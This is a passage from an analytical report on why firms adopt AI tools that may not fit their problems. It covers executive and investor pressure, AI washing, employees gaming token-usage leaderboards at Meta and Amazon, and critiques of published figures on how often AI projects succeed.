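This makes it especially hard to judge how often firms use a language model where scheduling software would do better. None of the five organisations here used a chatbot to draw up rosters, routes or plans. Accounts of this mismatch come mostly from people who advise firms or work in them, such as Gartner's Ramos and the engineers whom the research organisation RAND interviewed, and these accounts seldom name the firm. A wasteful roster also draws few complaints, so it is unlikely to lead to a court ruling or a news story.

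Some of these failures may already be out of date. A current model is unlikely to fail because of "nyc" or a misplaced "kid", and it would probably report Air Canada's policy correctly if given the policy page. But New York's chatbot was still giving inconsistent answers in 2025, when much better models were on sale. The city had either not upgraded it or not tested the upgrade well enough.

Other failures had little to do with the model. A better model would not have kept AllHere solvent, and it could not identify which of two contradictory policies a company meant to honour. Even if Commonwealth Bank's voice bot had handled 4,000 calls a week instead of 2,000, managers would still have needed to forecast how many calls would remain for staff before cutting 45 jobs.

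## Pressure from boards, investors and usage targets, 2023 to 2026

A contractor said the officials in charge of New York's chatbot did not let concerns slow the project. Staff in many companies describe similar pressure from above. It comes from chief executives who fear falling behind and investors who like to hear about AI. At some companies, it has led programmers to leave AI agents doing work that nobody needs.

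### Investing before the value is clear

In a survey for IBM's *5 mindshifts to supercharge business growth* (2025), 64% of chief executives said the risk of falling behind drives them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. Only 37% said it was better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" when adopting technology, so at least 27% were investing early without holding that view. Their concern about falling behind resembles the competitive pressure in the bandwagon model.

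The same chief executives said only 25% of their AI initiatives had delivered the returns they expected. Half said the pace of recent investment had left their organisation with disconnected technology. These answers don't prove that most of the money went on the wrong tools, since an initiative can miss an optimistic target and still pay for itself. The question about falling behind covered technology in general, not just AI.

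IBM's next study, *Rewiring the C-suite* (IBM Institute for Business Value, 2026), surveyed 2,000 chief executives. In 2024 nearly half had expected advanced AI to be mainly driving growth by 2026, but in 2026 only 10% said that it was. IBM had changed its definition of advanced AI from generative AI to AI agents, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, nearly three-quarters now expect AI to be mainly driving growth by 2030.

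IBM's advice suits its business, which includes selling AI software and consulting. In the foreword, its vice chairman, Gary Cohn, writes that AI "rewards decisiveness and penalizes hesitation". The study also reports that companies with "AI-first" chief executives had 17% higher revenue growth over three years. Chief executives qualified as AI-first if they agreed with five statements. These included that their company has a team assessing the impact of quantum computing, which IBM also sells, and that it chooses AI projects more for long-term advantage than for short-term returns. A company that is already growing fast can more easily fund such a team and wait for returns, so the growth may have come before the AI.

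In January 2026 the consultancy BCG published a survey of 2,360 executives, including 640 chief executives. Half of the chief executives believed that their jobs depended on getting AI right, and 94% planned to invest at least as much as before even if AI did not pay off in the next year. BCG has a commercial interest in AI investment because its BCG X division builds technology for clients, and it advises companies to "commit investments at scale".

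Fear of losing their job could make a chief executive buy AI more carefully or more hastily. A board that punishes losses on AI gives the chief executive a strong reason to compare each tool with the older method, while a board that punishes looking slow makes it safer to buy quickly and to buy what everyone else is buying. BCG describes the threat both as failing to get AI right and as AI not paying off, so its figure does not show which fear is more common. Continuing to invest without an immediate return can also be sensible, since the companies in Wang's study did not do better until the third year.

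The regional results suggest that some chief executives invest in AI without much conviction. About three-quarters of those in India and Greater China were confident that AI would pay off, compared with 52% in the United States and 44% in Britain. Western chief executives were also more likely to say their organisations were investing to avoid falling behind or because of pressure.

### What companies tell investors

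Chief executives have a financial reason to associate themselves with a popular technology. Staw and Epstein, and later Wang, found that pay rose at companies linked to management and technology fashions. Talking about AI costs much less than buying it, so companies are tempted to exaggerate their use of it, a practice known as AI washing.

Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, compared what 721 American public companies said about AI between 2016 and mid-2024 with the staff they employed. The study left out technology companies because they sell AI products. To measure talk, Li took the prepared remarks that executives read out in quarterly calls with investors. For each year, software found the 100 terms that executives used most like the term "AI" and gave each a similarity score. ChatGPT then filtered out passages that were not about the company's own in-house investment. The score for the rest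 was:

AI talk = 100 × (number of uses of each AI term × its similarity score, added up) / total words

If an executive says "machine learning" five times in 4,000 words, and the term has a similarity score of 0.8, the company scores 0.1. To measure investment, Li used a database of employees' CVs:

AI hiring = 100 × positions whose descriptions contain an AI term / all positions with descriptions

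Companies that talked more about AI also employed more AI staff, mostly because large, established companies do more of both. When Li compared each company with its own past, more talk did not predict more AI staff over the next two years, though it had before 2019. In a later poster, also titled *AI Washing*, Li counts 246 occasions between 2016 and mid-2022 when a company talked about investing in AI and then hired nobody for AI work over the next two years.

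The poster also reports how share prices moved, relative to the market, when a company's talk or AI staffing was one standard deviation higher (a common unit for how much companies vary):

| | Three days around the investor call | Within a year |
|---|---|---|
| More AI talk | up 0.2% | down 1.9% |
| More AI staff | no immediate effect | up 9.3% |

Share prices rose slightly after companies talked about AI, then fell later. The size of the fall is uncertain. In the earlier version of the study, talk about AI was still associated with small gains a year later, and only companies that talked about it without hiring did worse.

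A brief rise of 0.2% in the share price is small, but it can matter when a company is selling new shares. When an investor call took place within a week of such a sale, executives talked much more about AI, although the company had not increased its AI staff. The share price rise that followed AI talk was also about seven times larger than usual. Executives' personal wealth seems to matter too. Li compared chief executives whose wealth depended most on their company's share price with those whose wealth depended on it least. After the release of ChatGPT, AI talk rose by about 0.9 standard deviations more in companies led by the first group, but AI hiring differed little.

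Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, found a similar pattern at about 2,300 Chinese companies, where a company's talk about AI did not predict its later investment. They measured talk by how often companies used AI terms in reports and presentations, and raised the score if an AI model judged that the charts did not support the text. They measured investment by combining patents, spending on software and data, and research pay. Share prices rose in the days around an announcement, but over 180 days they fell at companies that talked a lot and invested little. The companies in this last group had also been unusually enthusiastic about blockchain and the metaverse a few years earlier.

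Wen and Guo classify 12.4% of their quarterly observations as AI washing, but this figure is weak evidence of how many companies exaggerate. They flag a company if its talk about AI is in the top 30% for its industry and its investment over the next year is in the bottom half. If talk and investment were unrelated, the rule would flag 15% of observations (half of 30%).

The falls in share prices have another possible explanation, because both studies identify empty talk partly by what a company does afterwards. If a company announces an AI project in good faith and then loses its largest customer, it may cancel the project and its shares may fall, even though nobody exaggerated.

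Li found that funds specialising in AI preferred companies that hired AI staff and tended to avoid those that only talked about AI. In China, long-term investors sold shares in companies that talked a lot about AI but invested little in it, while short-term investors bought them.

More talk about AI does not necessarily mean more exaggeration. Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, examined regulatory filings from companies that had belonged to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Passages about AI rose from 29 per 100 filings in 2017–2022 to 185 in 2023–2025. Those describing AI in actual use rose from about 8 to 25, so their share fell from 26% to 13%. Most of the other new passages were general or unclear, and the shares describing plans or trials did not grow. A general passage may be a useful warning about risk rather than a boast. Companies may also understate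 their investment to hide it from rivals, which Ju calls "AI hushing" in *Caught up in the AI rat race*.

None of these measures shows whether an AI tool fitted its problem. Li's figures do not capture a company that buys a useful AI product and needs no AI specialists to run it. A company that hires fifty specialists may have them build a rostering tool that works less well than a solver. A company that only talks about AI may mislead its investors, but it has not paid for a tool it doesn't need.

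### Managers who must deliver

Technology managers have to turn a chief executive's promises into working systems. In an IBM survey of 2,000 senior technology executives in early 2026, four in five said they felt pressure from their chief executive to transform the organisation with AI. Only 11% felt prepared for the number of AI agents they expected to deploy over the next year, the trade publication CIO Dive reported.

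Seven in ten said teams in their organisation were deploying AI faster than the IT department could track. Two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said they had to answer for AI systems they did not fully control. A manager who doesn't know which AI systems the company runs cannot compare them with the methods they replaced, so pressure for speed makes a poor fit harder to notice.

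CIO Dive also cites a survey by Writer, in which 61% of executives feared losing their jobs if they failed to lead their organisation through the transition to AI. Writer sells AI to businesses, and IBM sells software for controlling AI systems, which its study recommends. Neither company has much reason to ask whether some of these projects should go ahead. Still, a technology manager whose budget depends on the chief executive probably has little to gain from saying that an existing system already works.

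### AI in place of a few rules

Engineers sometimes receive instructions that name the tool before anyone has looked at the problem. For RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), researchers interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers, each with at least five years' experience of building AI or machine-learning models. One explained that his teams sometimes had to apply AI to data with only a handful of dominant patterns. "A few simple if-then rules" could quickly have captured these, according to the passage quoted in ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?*

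The repair firm from the earlier example might need only two such rules to reduce wasted visits:

- If a job needs a part that is out of stock, postpone the visit.
- If a customer has missed two appointments, phone before sending a technician.

A machine-learning model might find the same patterns in thousands of past visits, but the firm would have to collect and clean the records, train the model and keep checking its predictions. The rules take an afternoon to write, and a dispatcher can see from them why a visit was postponed.

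Leaders also gave engineers the wrong goal. ITPro reports RAND's example of a business that asks for an algorithm to set a product's price. The leaders want the most profitable price, but the engineers may assume the goal is to sell as many items as possible. If so, a more advanced algorithm would only make the firm better at increasing sales, not profit.

Engineers also caused some of the trouble. *AI Apocalypse*, a trade blog's summary of the study, reports that many engineers like to use the latest technology even when a simpler solution would do. Academics RAND interviewed described a similar problem in universities, where colleagues considered an AI project a success only if it led to a publication.

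These interviews show that managers do order AI for problems that simple rules could solve, but not how often. RAND asked technical staff why projects fail, and the staff probably noticed their leaders' mistakes more readily than their own. The leaders might have described the same projects differently, for example as a way for staff to gain experience on an easy problem before trying a hard one.

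### Choosing a tool for the CV

An engineer may also choose a fashionable tool to help get the next job, which programmers jokingly call résumé-driven development. For *Résumé-Driven Development* (2021), Fritzsch, Wyrich and colleagues surveyed 591 software professionals, some of whom also recruited staff. Of those in technical roles, 82% believed that using trending technologies at work made them more attractive to future employers. They seem to have been right, since 60% of those who recruited agreed that trends influenced their job advertisements. A follow-up article, *Resist the Hype! Practical Recommendations to Cope With Résumé-Driven Development* (2023), notes that recruiters spend an average of seven seconds looking at a CV. In that time, they can spot the name of a well-known tool more easily than a sensible decision not to use it.

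The problem arises because engineers can benefit from choices that cost their employers money. Suppose an engineer at the repair firm could build a rostering program with a free solver in two weeks, or spend twelve weeks building an AI agent that does the same job. If the engineer builds the agent, the firm pays for the extra ten weeks and the later maintenance, while the engineer gains experience that other employers want. Managers make this more likely when they advertise for trending skills, because the adverts attract people who hope to use those skills.

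However, the survey measured beliefs and did not check whether anyone had chosen a worse tool because of them. It also took place before ChatGPT was released. Employers can benefit from modern tools too, if the tools help them recruit good staff. A firm that can no longer find anyone to maintain an old program may reasonably replace it, even if it still runs well.

### Counting tokens at Meta and Amazon

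In 2026 several technology companies found that they were encouraging waste by measuring AI use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Suppliers usually charge businesses by the token, so a company can easily see how much each employee uses.

At Meta, an employee independently built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude models. It covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the 250 who used the most tokens, and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Meta's head of personnel had already told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, according to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026).

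Meta employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. The top user used 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average. Munis calculates that this person's use could have cost more than $1.4 million at Anthropic's prices, though Meta probably pays less.

Some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their usage totals. Engineers at Meta told Gergely Orosz, who writes *The Pulse*, a newsletter about the software industry, that the employees at the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work. One engineer also blamed some service failures on carelessly generated code.

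An engineer at Microsoft, which had a similar leaderboard, described the methods in more detail. The engineer did not want to win but was afraid of appearing to use too little AI, so they asked an AI tool questions that the company's documentation already answered, although the tool took ten times as long. They also had it build features that nobody would ever use and do work that would have been much faster by hand. At Salesforce, a program on employees' computers showed the minimum they should spend, recently $170 a month across two AI tools. Some employees looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed to be slightly above average.

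An anonymous Microsoft engineer reported using an AI tool to look better in the statistics, despite knowing that the documentation was faster. This is unusually direct evidence of why someone uses a tool that does not fit, since managers rarely explain why they copied another firm. It is one account, though it resembles those from Meta, Salesforce and Amazon.

Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI tools every week and tracked consumption on internal leaderboards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Big tech has a tokenmaxxing habit*. One leaderboard, Kirorank, scored employees on their activity on Kiro, Amazon's AI platform for developers, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. Amazon said the figures would not affect performance reviews, but several employees believed their managers watched the figures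 anyway. 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated* reported that one employee admitted to cheating after managers complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough.

### Goodhart's law

The principle behind this waste is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. A measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target, as Roytburg (2026) explains in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*.

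Suppose one developer uses 40 million tokens a month on useful work and another uses 10 million. Before the company rewards high totals, neither has a reason to waste tokens, so the totals show fairly well who has found more uses for the tool. Then the company publishes a leaderboard, and the second developer takes first place by leaving an agent running overnight on a program nobody wants, which adds 50 million tokens. The token count is still accurate, but it no longer shows whose methods others should copy.

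Token counts were a weak measure of success even before anyone inflated them, because they measure cost rather than results. Gergely compares them to lines of code, which companies once used to judge programmers. A programmer can write a hundred lines where ten would do, and the best programmers often solve a problem with very little code.

The cost of a target depends partly on its form. A developer can meet a weekly-use target with one pointless question, which costs almost nothing. A ranking sets no upper limit on use, because each person has to beat everyone else. Salesforce's minimum also encouraged waste, but employees had less reason to continue once they reached it.

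### Why the tracking ended

The Claudeonomics leaderboard disappeared within two days of the first press report about it. A message on the page said that someone had shared its data outside the company. Meta told Munis that the employee who built it had decided to remove it, and that the company had not asked them to. Gergely suspects that managers had realised how much waste it encouraged, while one Meta engineer thought that the company had wanted more AI use all along, to collect examples for training its own coding model. There is little evidence for either explanation. Meta kept a separate, official dashboard of token use for software engineers.

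When Amazon closed its leaderboard, it told staff that the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use. It told the Financial Times that the leaderboard had never been an official tool, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* But Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told employees that the leaderboard had created extra costs, and said, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." All three statements could be true, but only Treadwell acknowledged the waste. Amazon later issued guidelines telling engineers that AI would be central to software development but that usage was not the goal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*.

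By the summer of 2026, companies that had recently wanted employees to use AI more were trying to limit that use. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) names Meta, Uber and AT&T among those setting caps. Uber set a limit of $1,500 a month for each employee after spending its whole AI budget for the year in four months (Rogelberg, 2026, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*). A cap limits the bill but, like a usage target, does not distinguish between good and bad uses. It may stop a developer in the middle of valuable work while allowing a colleague to waste $1,400.

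### The case for pushing people to try AI

Companies had a reasonable motive for encouraging AI use, even if they chose a poor measure. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that Amazon's approach did not sound healthy, but that most people will not try something new without an incentive. An employee who tries an unfamiliar tool loses time at first and may look less productive than colleagues who keep to the old method. Employees therefore have the same reason to wait as firms that hope to learn from each other's trials.

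People's judgements of AI tools also go out of date quickly. A developer who rightly gave up on a coding tool in 2025 might find it useful a year later, but may never try it again without a push.

The possible gains are large enough to justify some waste. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent as much on tokens as he earned and was five to ten times more productive. If this is true, the spending is worthwhile, because it doubled the engineer's cost but raised his output at least fivefold. But Bosworth was describing one exceptional person at a company with a large stake in AI's success. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that process the tokens, said that he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. That engineer would have to produce at least 50% more to cover the cost.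 Huang did not explain why half of salary was the right amount.

Shopify, which makes software for online shops, encouraged AI use with better protection against waste. In 2025 it built the earliest token leaderboard that Gergely knows of. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, wanted to celebrate the heaviest users but also to find out what they were doing. Shopify then added several safeguards:

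- Thawar talks to the people who spend the most about what they are using AI for. Someone who had left an agent running for no reason would have to explain it.
- If a person's spending jumps within a day, Shopify can cut off access until that person confirms that the spending was deliberate. This has caught agents that were running out of control, and also revealed faults in the company's own systems.
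- The company renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" so that people would not compete to reach the top.

Thawar also learned more from checking whose tokens were the most expensive than from checking who had used the most. He found that developers with expensive tokens were doing detailed work that others could learn from. This is Shopify's own account, and it gives no figures on whether developers produced more. The arrangement would be harder to run at a company of Meta's size, where one person could not talk to all of the heaviest users.

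Scott Wu, the chief executive of Cognition, which sells an AI programming agent, suggests ranking engineers by what they produce instead of how many tokens they use. Output is closer than token use to what companies want, but Goodhart's law applies to it too. If a company counts finished features, its engineers can divide one large feature into five small ones, so managers still have to look at the work.

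A company could instead require each developer to try an AI tool on one real task a month and compare it with the usual method. This would still get people to try something new, but it would not reward them for preferring AI. The Microsoft engineer could then have met the target by reporting that using the documentation was ten times faster than using the AI tool.

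## Estimates of how often AI projects pay off, 2018 to 2026

Companies count tokens partly because the value of AI is much harder to measure. Published estimates of how often AI pays off range from 5% to 75%, mainly because researchers counted different things. Some counted pilots that reached everyday use, and others counted companies whose executives had noticed a gain. Some of the best-known early figures were forecasts.

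### Where the 80% figure came from

The claim that over 80% of AI projects fail seems to have started with estimates for big data projects, which analyse very large collections of records, with or without AI. Gartner (2015) predicted that, through 2017, companies would abandon 60% of these projects without getting beyond pilots and experiments.

In November 2017 Nick Heudecker, a Gartner analyst, called this forecast "too conservative" and put the failure rate "closer to 85 percent" (Asay, 2017, *85% of big data projects fail*). An article from INFORMS (2019), the American professional society for operations research, repeated both figures and traced the second to interviews with analysts in large organisations. Interviews are a good way to learn why projects fail, but they give a reliable failure rate only if the researchers choose the projects fairly and define failure in advance.

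Three months after Heudecker's remark, the same number appeared in a forecast by Gartner (2018) that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams in charge. A project can deliver erroneous outcomes and still succeed, since a model that forecasts travel times from biased records may be far better than a dispatcher's guesses. An unbiased model may also be of no use to anyone. Gartner also had few projects to judge by, since only 4% of the technology chiefs in its survey had implemented AI.

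Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* suggests that writers misread this forecast as the claim that 85% of AI projects "fail to deliver". The same press release advised companies not to seek direct financial gains from their first AI projects, and to expect, at best, lessons for later ones. A company that took this advice and learned something useful would count as a failure in any survey that measures only profit.

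Similar figures followed in 2019. satishgupta, in *How many % of Machine Learning projects “fail”?*, a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, lists three of them:

- Gartner predicted that 80% of AI projects would "remain alchemy, run by wizards" through 2020.
- A survey for Alegion, a supplier of training data, reported that 78% of projects stall at some stage before deployment.
- A VentureBeat headline stated that 87% of data science projects never reach production.

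The figures of 78%, 80%, 85% and 87% that appear in different articles do not all measure the same thing. A project can stall and then recover, and one run by "wizards" may make a lot of money. The similarity of the figures is therefore weak evidence of how often AI projects pay off. RAND's interviews with engineers explain why projects fail but do not establish how many do.

Gartner's later surveys of real projects were less pessimistic. Gartner (2022) found that an average of 54% of AI projects went from pilot to production. The share that paid off may be lower, since a company can lose money on a tool it uses every day. In the same survey, 80% of executives thought automation could be applied to any business decision, which suggests that many were not asking whether it fitted.

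Gartner (2026) asked 782 managers of companies' servers, networks and other IT systems about their uses of AI. Of these uses, 28% fully succeeded and met expectations for returns, and 20% failed outright. The other 52% fell in between, so the failure rate is 20% or 72%, depending on whether those count as failures.

Chief executives told IBM that 25% of AI initiatives had delivered the expected returns, which is close to the 28% figure. Both figures depend on how high expectations were set, because a tool that costs $200,000 and saves $600,000 still misses a target of $1 million.

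Most managers can also have a success with AI even when most projects do not succeed. In the 2026 survey, 77% of managers had at least one successful use of AI. If every manager had tried independent projects, each with a 28% chance of success, the expected share would be 73% with four projects per manager and 81% with five.

### The MIT NANDA report

A much more alarming figure spread in August 2025. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The GenAI Divide* that companies had invested $30–40 billion in generative AI but that "95% of organizations are getting zero return". They produced it with Project NANDA, which grew out of the MIT Media Lab and develops infrastructure for AI agents. News outlets reported that an MIT study had found that 95% of AI pilots fail. Wiblin (2026), an AI podcast host, says the story contributed to a fall in technology shares.

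The figure appears to come from a chart showing how many organisations had investigated, piloted and successfully implemented two kinds of tool. Here it is with one row added:

| | General-purpose models, such as ChatGPT | Custom or task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |
| Successes as a share of those that piloted | 80% | 25% |

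Of every 100 organisations, 60 investigated a custom tool, 20 piloted one and 5 succeeded. The success rate is therefore 5% of all organisations but 25% of those that ran a pilot. Of the 95 organisations counted as failures, 80 never ran a pilot. The repair firm from the earlier example would be among the 95 if it had considered a custom AI rostering tool and made the good decision to reject it because ordinary scheduling software was cheaper.

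Challapally and colleagues use the 5% figure to make three different claims. Their summary first applies it to organisations, then states that 5% of "integrated AI pilots" are extracting millions in value. Later, they use it for the share of custom tools that reach production. The chart directly supports only the claim about custom tools. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, adds that the chart does not explain how the groups at each stage are related, so even the 25% holds only if every organisation that succeeded had first run a pilot.

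### What the 5% rests on

Between January and June 2025 the researchers interviewed people from 52 organisations, collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They acknowledged that organisations willing to talk might differ from the rest, and called the percentages in the chart "directionally accurate".

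Wiblin thinks the chart rests on the 52 interviews alone. If so, 5% is two or three organisations, and about ten had run pilots. The corrected figure of 25% is more meaningful than 5% but no more precise. If three of the ten succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 11% to 60%, even if the organisations had been a random sample.

The definition of success also varies. In the main text, a custom tool succeeded if users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The effect had to be large, but an enthusiastic remark might be enough evidence of it. In the appendix, success means use beyond the pilot stage with measurable results. The researchers measured returns six months after the pilot, which they conceded might be too soon for complex systems.

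In *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* (2025), Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, objected that a project without a marked effect has not necessarily had zero return, since it may have broken even or made a modest profit. He also noted that the interview questions included one about measurable returns from generative AI, but that the report did not give the answers. He called on Project NANDA to release its data or retract the report.

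Some of the report's other findings are hard to reconcile with its headline. Several companies had saved $2–10 million a year by ending contracts with outside firms that handled customer service and documents. Employees at more than 90% of the companies regularly used their own AI tools for work. Challapally and colleagues gave this little weight because, in their view, such tools mainly improve individual productivity, not profit. This distinction can make sense, though Wiblin finds it odd. If an employee finishes a report an hour early and the company has no other use for that hour, its profit stays the same.

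The figures on buying and building tools are also confusing. According to the text, tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools built in-house about 33%. If every pilot belonged to one of these groups, the overall rate would be at least 33%, not 25%. A table in the same section gives nearly identical numbers as shares of all deployments, which would not be success rates.

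The researchers also had a reason to describe existing tools as failing, though this does not make their numbers wrong. They blamed the failures mainly on tools that do not remember or learn, recommended AI agents that do, and named NANDA among the technologies that would make such agents possible. Wiblin reports that all four researchers were developing or selling agent technology.

Some critics overstate how often AI projects succeed. Wiblin describes the result as a quarter of custom tools rapidly turning a profit, though a tool could qualify by improving productivity alone. Raynovich cites a database of more than 130 successful company projects as proof that 95% of companies cannot be failing, but a list of successes cannot prove this without a count of how many companies tried. Werbach is more careful, noting that the lack of proof that most projects fail does not mean that they succeed.

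### What the interviews suggest about fit

The interviews are more useful as a record of which tools succeeded and which struggled. Successful tools often summarised and routed calls, processed contracts and forms, or wrote repetitive code. Those that struggled often involved complex internal logic or "optimization based on proprietary heuristics". This is consistent with the tests in which language models did poorly at producing a plan directly. But the researchers did not count these cases or compare the tools with solvers, so the pattern is only suggestive.

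The researchers also asked executives how they would divide a hypothetical $100 of AI spending. Sales and marketing received the largest share, which the report gives as about 70% in one place and about 50% in another. The researchers attributed this to sales results being easier to measure, since a manager can easily show a board how many product demonstrations the sales team gave. Savings in purchasing or accounts are harder to show, although some of the largest gains came from such work. A company may therefore use AI on a problem because the results will be visible, even if solving another problem would be more valuable.

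Some buyers openly followed others. A head of procurement at a consumer goods company said that, because of the number of sales pitches they received, "we rely heavily on peer recommendations and referrals from our network". Relying on peers saves time, but it can also start the informational cascades described earlier.

Two months after the 95% headlines, a Wharton report on generative AI gave the opposite impression, with a headline finding that 75% of enterprises were already seeing a positive return. *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) compares the two. A company that spends $100,000 on AI and gains $110,000 could fit both headlines, because its return is positive but the effect on its profits is too small to call marked.

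### What executives report about their own companies

Larger surveys give a better idea of the typical company. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Its samples, unlike NANDA's, were drawn to represent different kinds of firm. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no impact from it on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Since only about 30% of firms did not use AI, at least half of all firms must have used it and noticed no effect on productivity.

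Many of these firms may have used AI only lightly, as the executives themselves did, at an average of 1.5 hours a week, so this does not mean that AI failed at half of all firms. A firm that pays for a few subscriptions will hardly see the effect in its overall output, even if the subscriptions are worth the money. Over the next three years, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%. About half of the expected productivity gain would therefore come from employing fewer people to do the same work.

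Even estimates of how many firms use AI depend on how the question is worded. In October 2025, 10% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services. The bureau then began asking about AI in "any business function", and by late April 2026 the share was 19.8%. Some of the increase was real growth, but part of it probably came from the new wording.

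Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, looked more closely at the gains. They surveyed nearly 750 American executives, mostly finance chiefs, between November 2025 and January 2026, and measured productivity in two ways. First, they asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker. Then they asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and calculated:

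implied productivity gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

If AI raised a firm's revenue by 1% and reduced its workforce by 0.4%, the implied gain would be 1.4%. The two methods gave quite different answers:

| | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain that executives reported | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Average gain implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |
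| Median implied gain | 0% | 0% |

Suppose an AI tool saves the repair firm's dispatcher an hour a day. The owner may truthfully report a productivity gain, but if the firm completes no more jobs, charges the same prices and keeps the same staff, the implied gain is zero. Baslandze and colleagues think the gap between reported and implied gains probably reflects delays before improvements bring in revenue, and improvements in quality that do not yet show up in revenue. The executives may also have overestimated what the tools achieved, especially if they had chosen the tools themselves.

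A minority of firms account for the average gains. In 2025 the implied gain was zero or negative for at least three-quarters of firms, while at least a tenth gained 3% or more. The averages include firms that had spent nothing on AI. Among firms that had invested in AI, the average implied gain in 2025 was between 0.8% and 1.5%, depending on the sector.

Some firms did not invest because they judged the technology a poor fit. Of the firms that had not invested by the end of 2025, 42% considered the technology too immature and 21% said it did not apply to their industry. Those judgements may have been wrong or may now be out of date, but they are reasons to compare tools, not signs that a project failed.

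Neither survey measures return on investment, because neither subtracts the cost of the AI from the gain. A 1% rise in revenue is an excellent result if the AI costs a few subscriptions, but a poor one if the AI costs 2% of revenue every year.

### Profits at large American companies

In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) compared profits, which take costs into account, with AI use at 510 large American companies from 2016 to 2025. They collected every paragraph about AI from the companies' annual regulatory filings and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, score each company's AI use in each year on a scale of 1 to 5. A score of 1 means no sign of use, 2 exploration, 3 roughly a pilot, 4 use in production, and 5 deep integration across the business.

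By 2025, 21% of the companies had reached level 4 or 5, up from 5% in 2022. Two-thirds of them were technology companies. Yu and colleagues then estimated how a company's net profit margin, the share of revenue it keeps as profit, differed from what it would be at level 1. The calculation allows for lasting differences between companies and for events that affect all companies in a given year. The second column below also allows for trends within each sector. These are the results outside the technology sector, in percentage points:

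| Stage of AI use | Difference in profit margin | After allowing for sector trends |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 1.7 lower | 1.6 lower |
| Pilot | 2.7 lower | 1.7 lower |
| In production | 2.4 higher | 3.2 higher |
| Deep integration | 12.6 higher | 15.0 higher |

For a company with $10 billion in revenue, a margin 2.7 percentage points lower means $270 million less profit. This dip could be due to chance once sector trends are taken into account, and technology companies showed no dip. Deep integration was associated with margins about 5 points higher, or 2.6 after allowing for sector trends, and this was the only effect that was statistically significant in both calculations.

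The gain of 12.6 points is too large to take at face value. The average margin in the data was 12%, so deep use of AI would roughly double an average company's profits. Only 19 companies outside the technology sector were at that stage, and margins across the whole sample ranged from −854% to 439%, so a few unusual companies could strongly affect the result. In a separate analysis of stock market valuations, Yu and colleagues found that two companies largely explained a surprising result.

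The scoring may also build in some of the relationship it is meant to test. A company scores 5 only if AI is "a core component of the firm's strategy and financial performance". A company that has lost money on AI is unlikely to describe it that way in a filing, so the top score may favour companies that are already doing well. The researchers warn that their results are correlations, and that profitable companies can better afford AI. They found no significant link between AI use and revenue per employee.

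### Why returns may fall before they rise

A dip at the pilot stage and a gain later would fit the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity falls a little and then rises a lot. The delayed gains from fashionable technology in Wang's study also fit this pattern. Part of the dip is real disruption, since people work more slowly while they learn. The rest comes from how companies measure productivity. Employees who clean data, train colleagues and redesign their work are building something valuable, but companies don't count it as output, so they record the cost at once and the benefit only later.

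Suppose the repair firm has ten employees who complete 200 jobs a week, or 20 each. In the first year, two of them stop doing repairs to set up an AI system full-time. The firm completes 160 jobs a week, so measured productivity falls by 20%, although nobody is working less hard. In the second year they return to repairs, and the system helps the team complete 220 jobs a week. With 50 working weeks a year, the firm loses 2,000 jobs in the first year and gains 1,000 in each later year, so it breaks even at the end of the third year.

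An evaluator would call this project a failure after six months but a clear success in the second year, although the firm would still be behind overall.

Computers are the usual historical example. Baslandze and colleagues cite the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American productivity growth picked up in the 1990s, and some economists credited firms that had reorganised their work around computers. Others argued that the gains were small compared with those from earlier inventions.

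The executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues seem to expect something similar. They reported an average gain of 1.8% for 2025, which matches the gain implied by the revenue and employment changes they expected in 2026. The researchers suggest that the benefits of the 2025 investments may take a year to reach sales. Executives in this survey have forecast their firms' total sales well in the past, which is reassuring, but the gain from AI is harder to check than total sales because nobody can observe what sales would have been without it.

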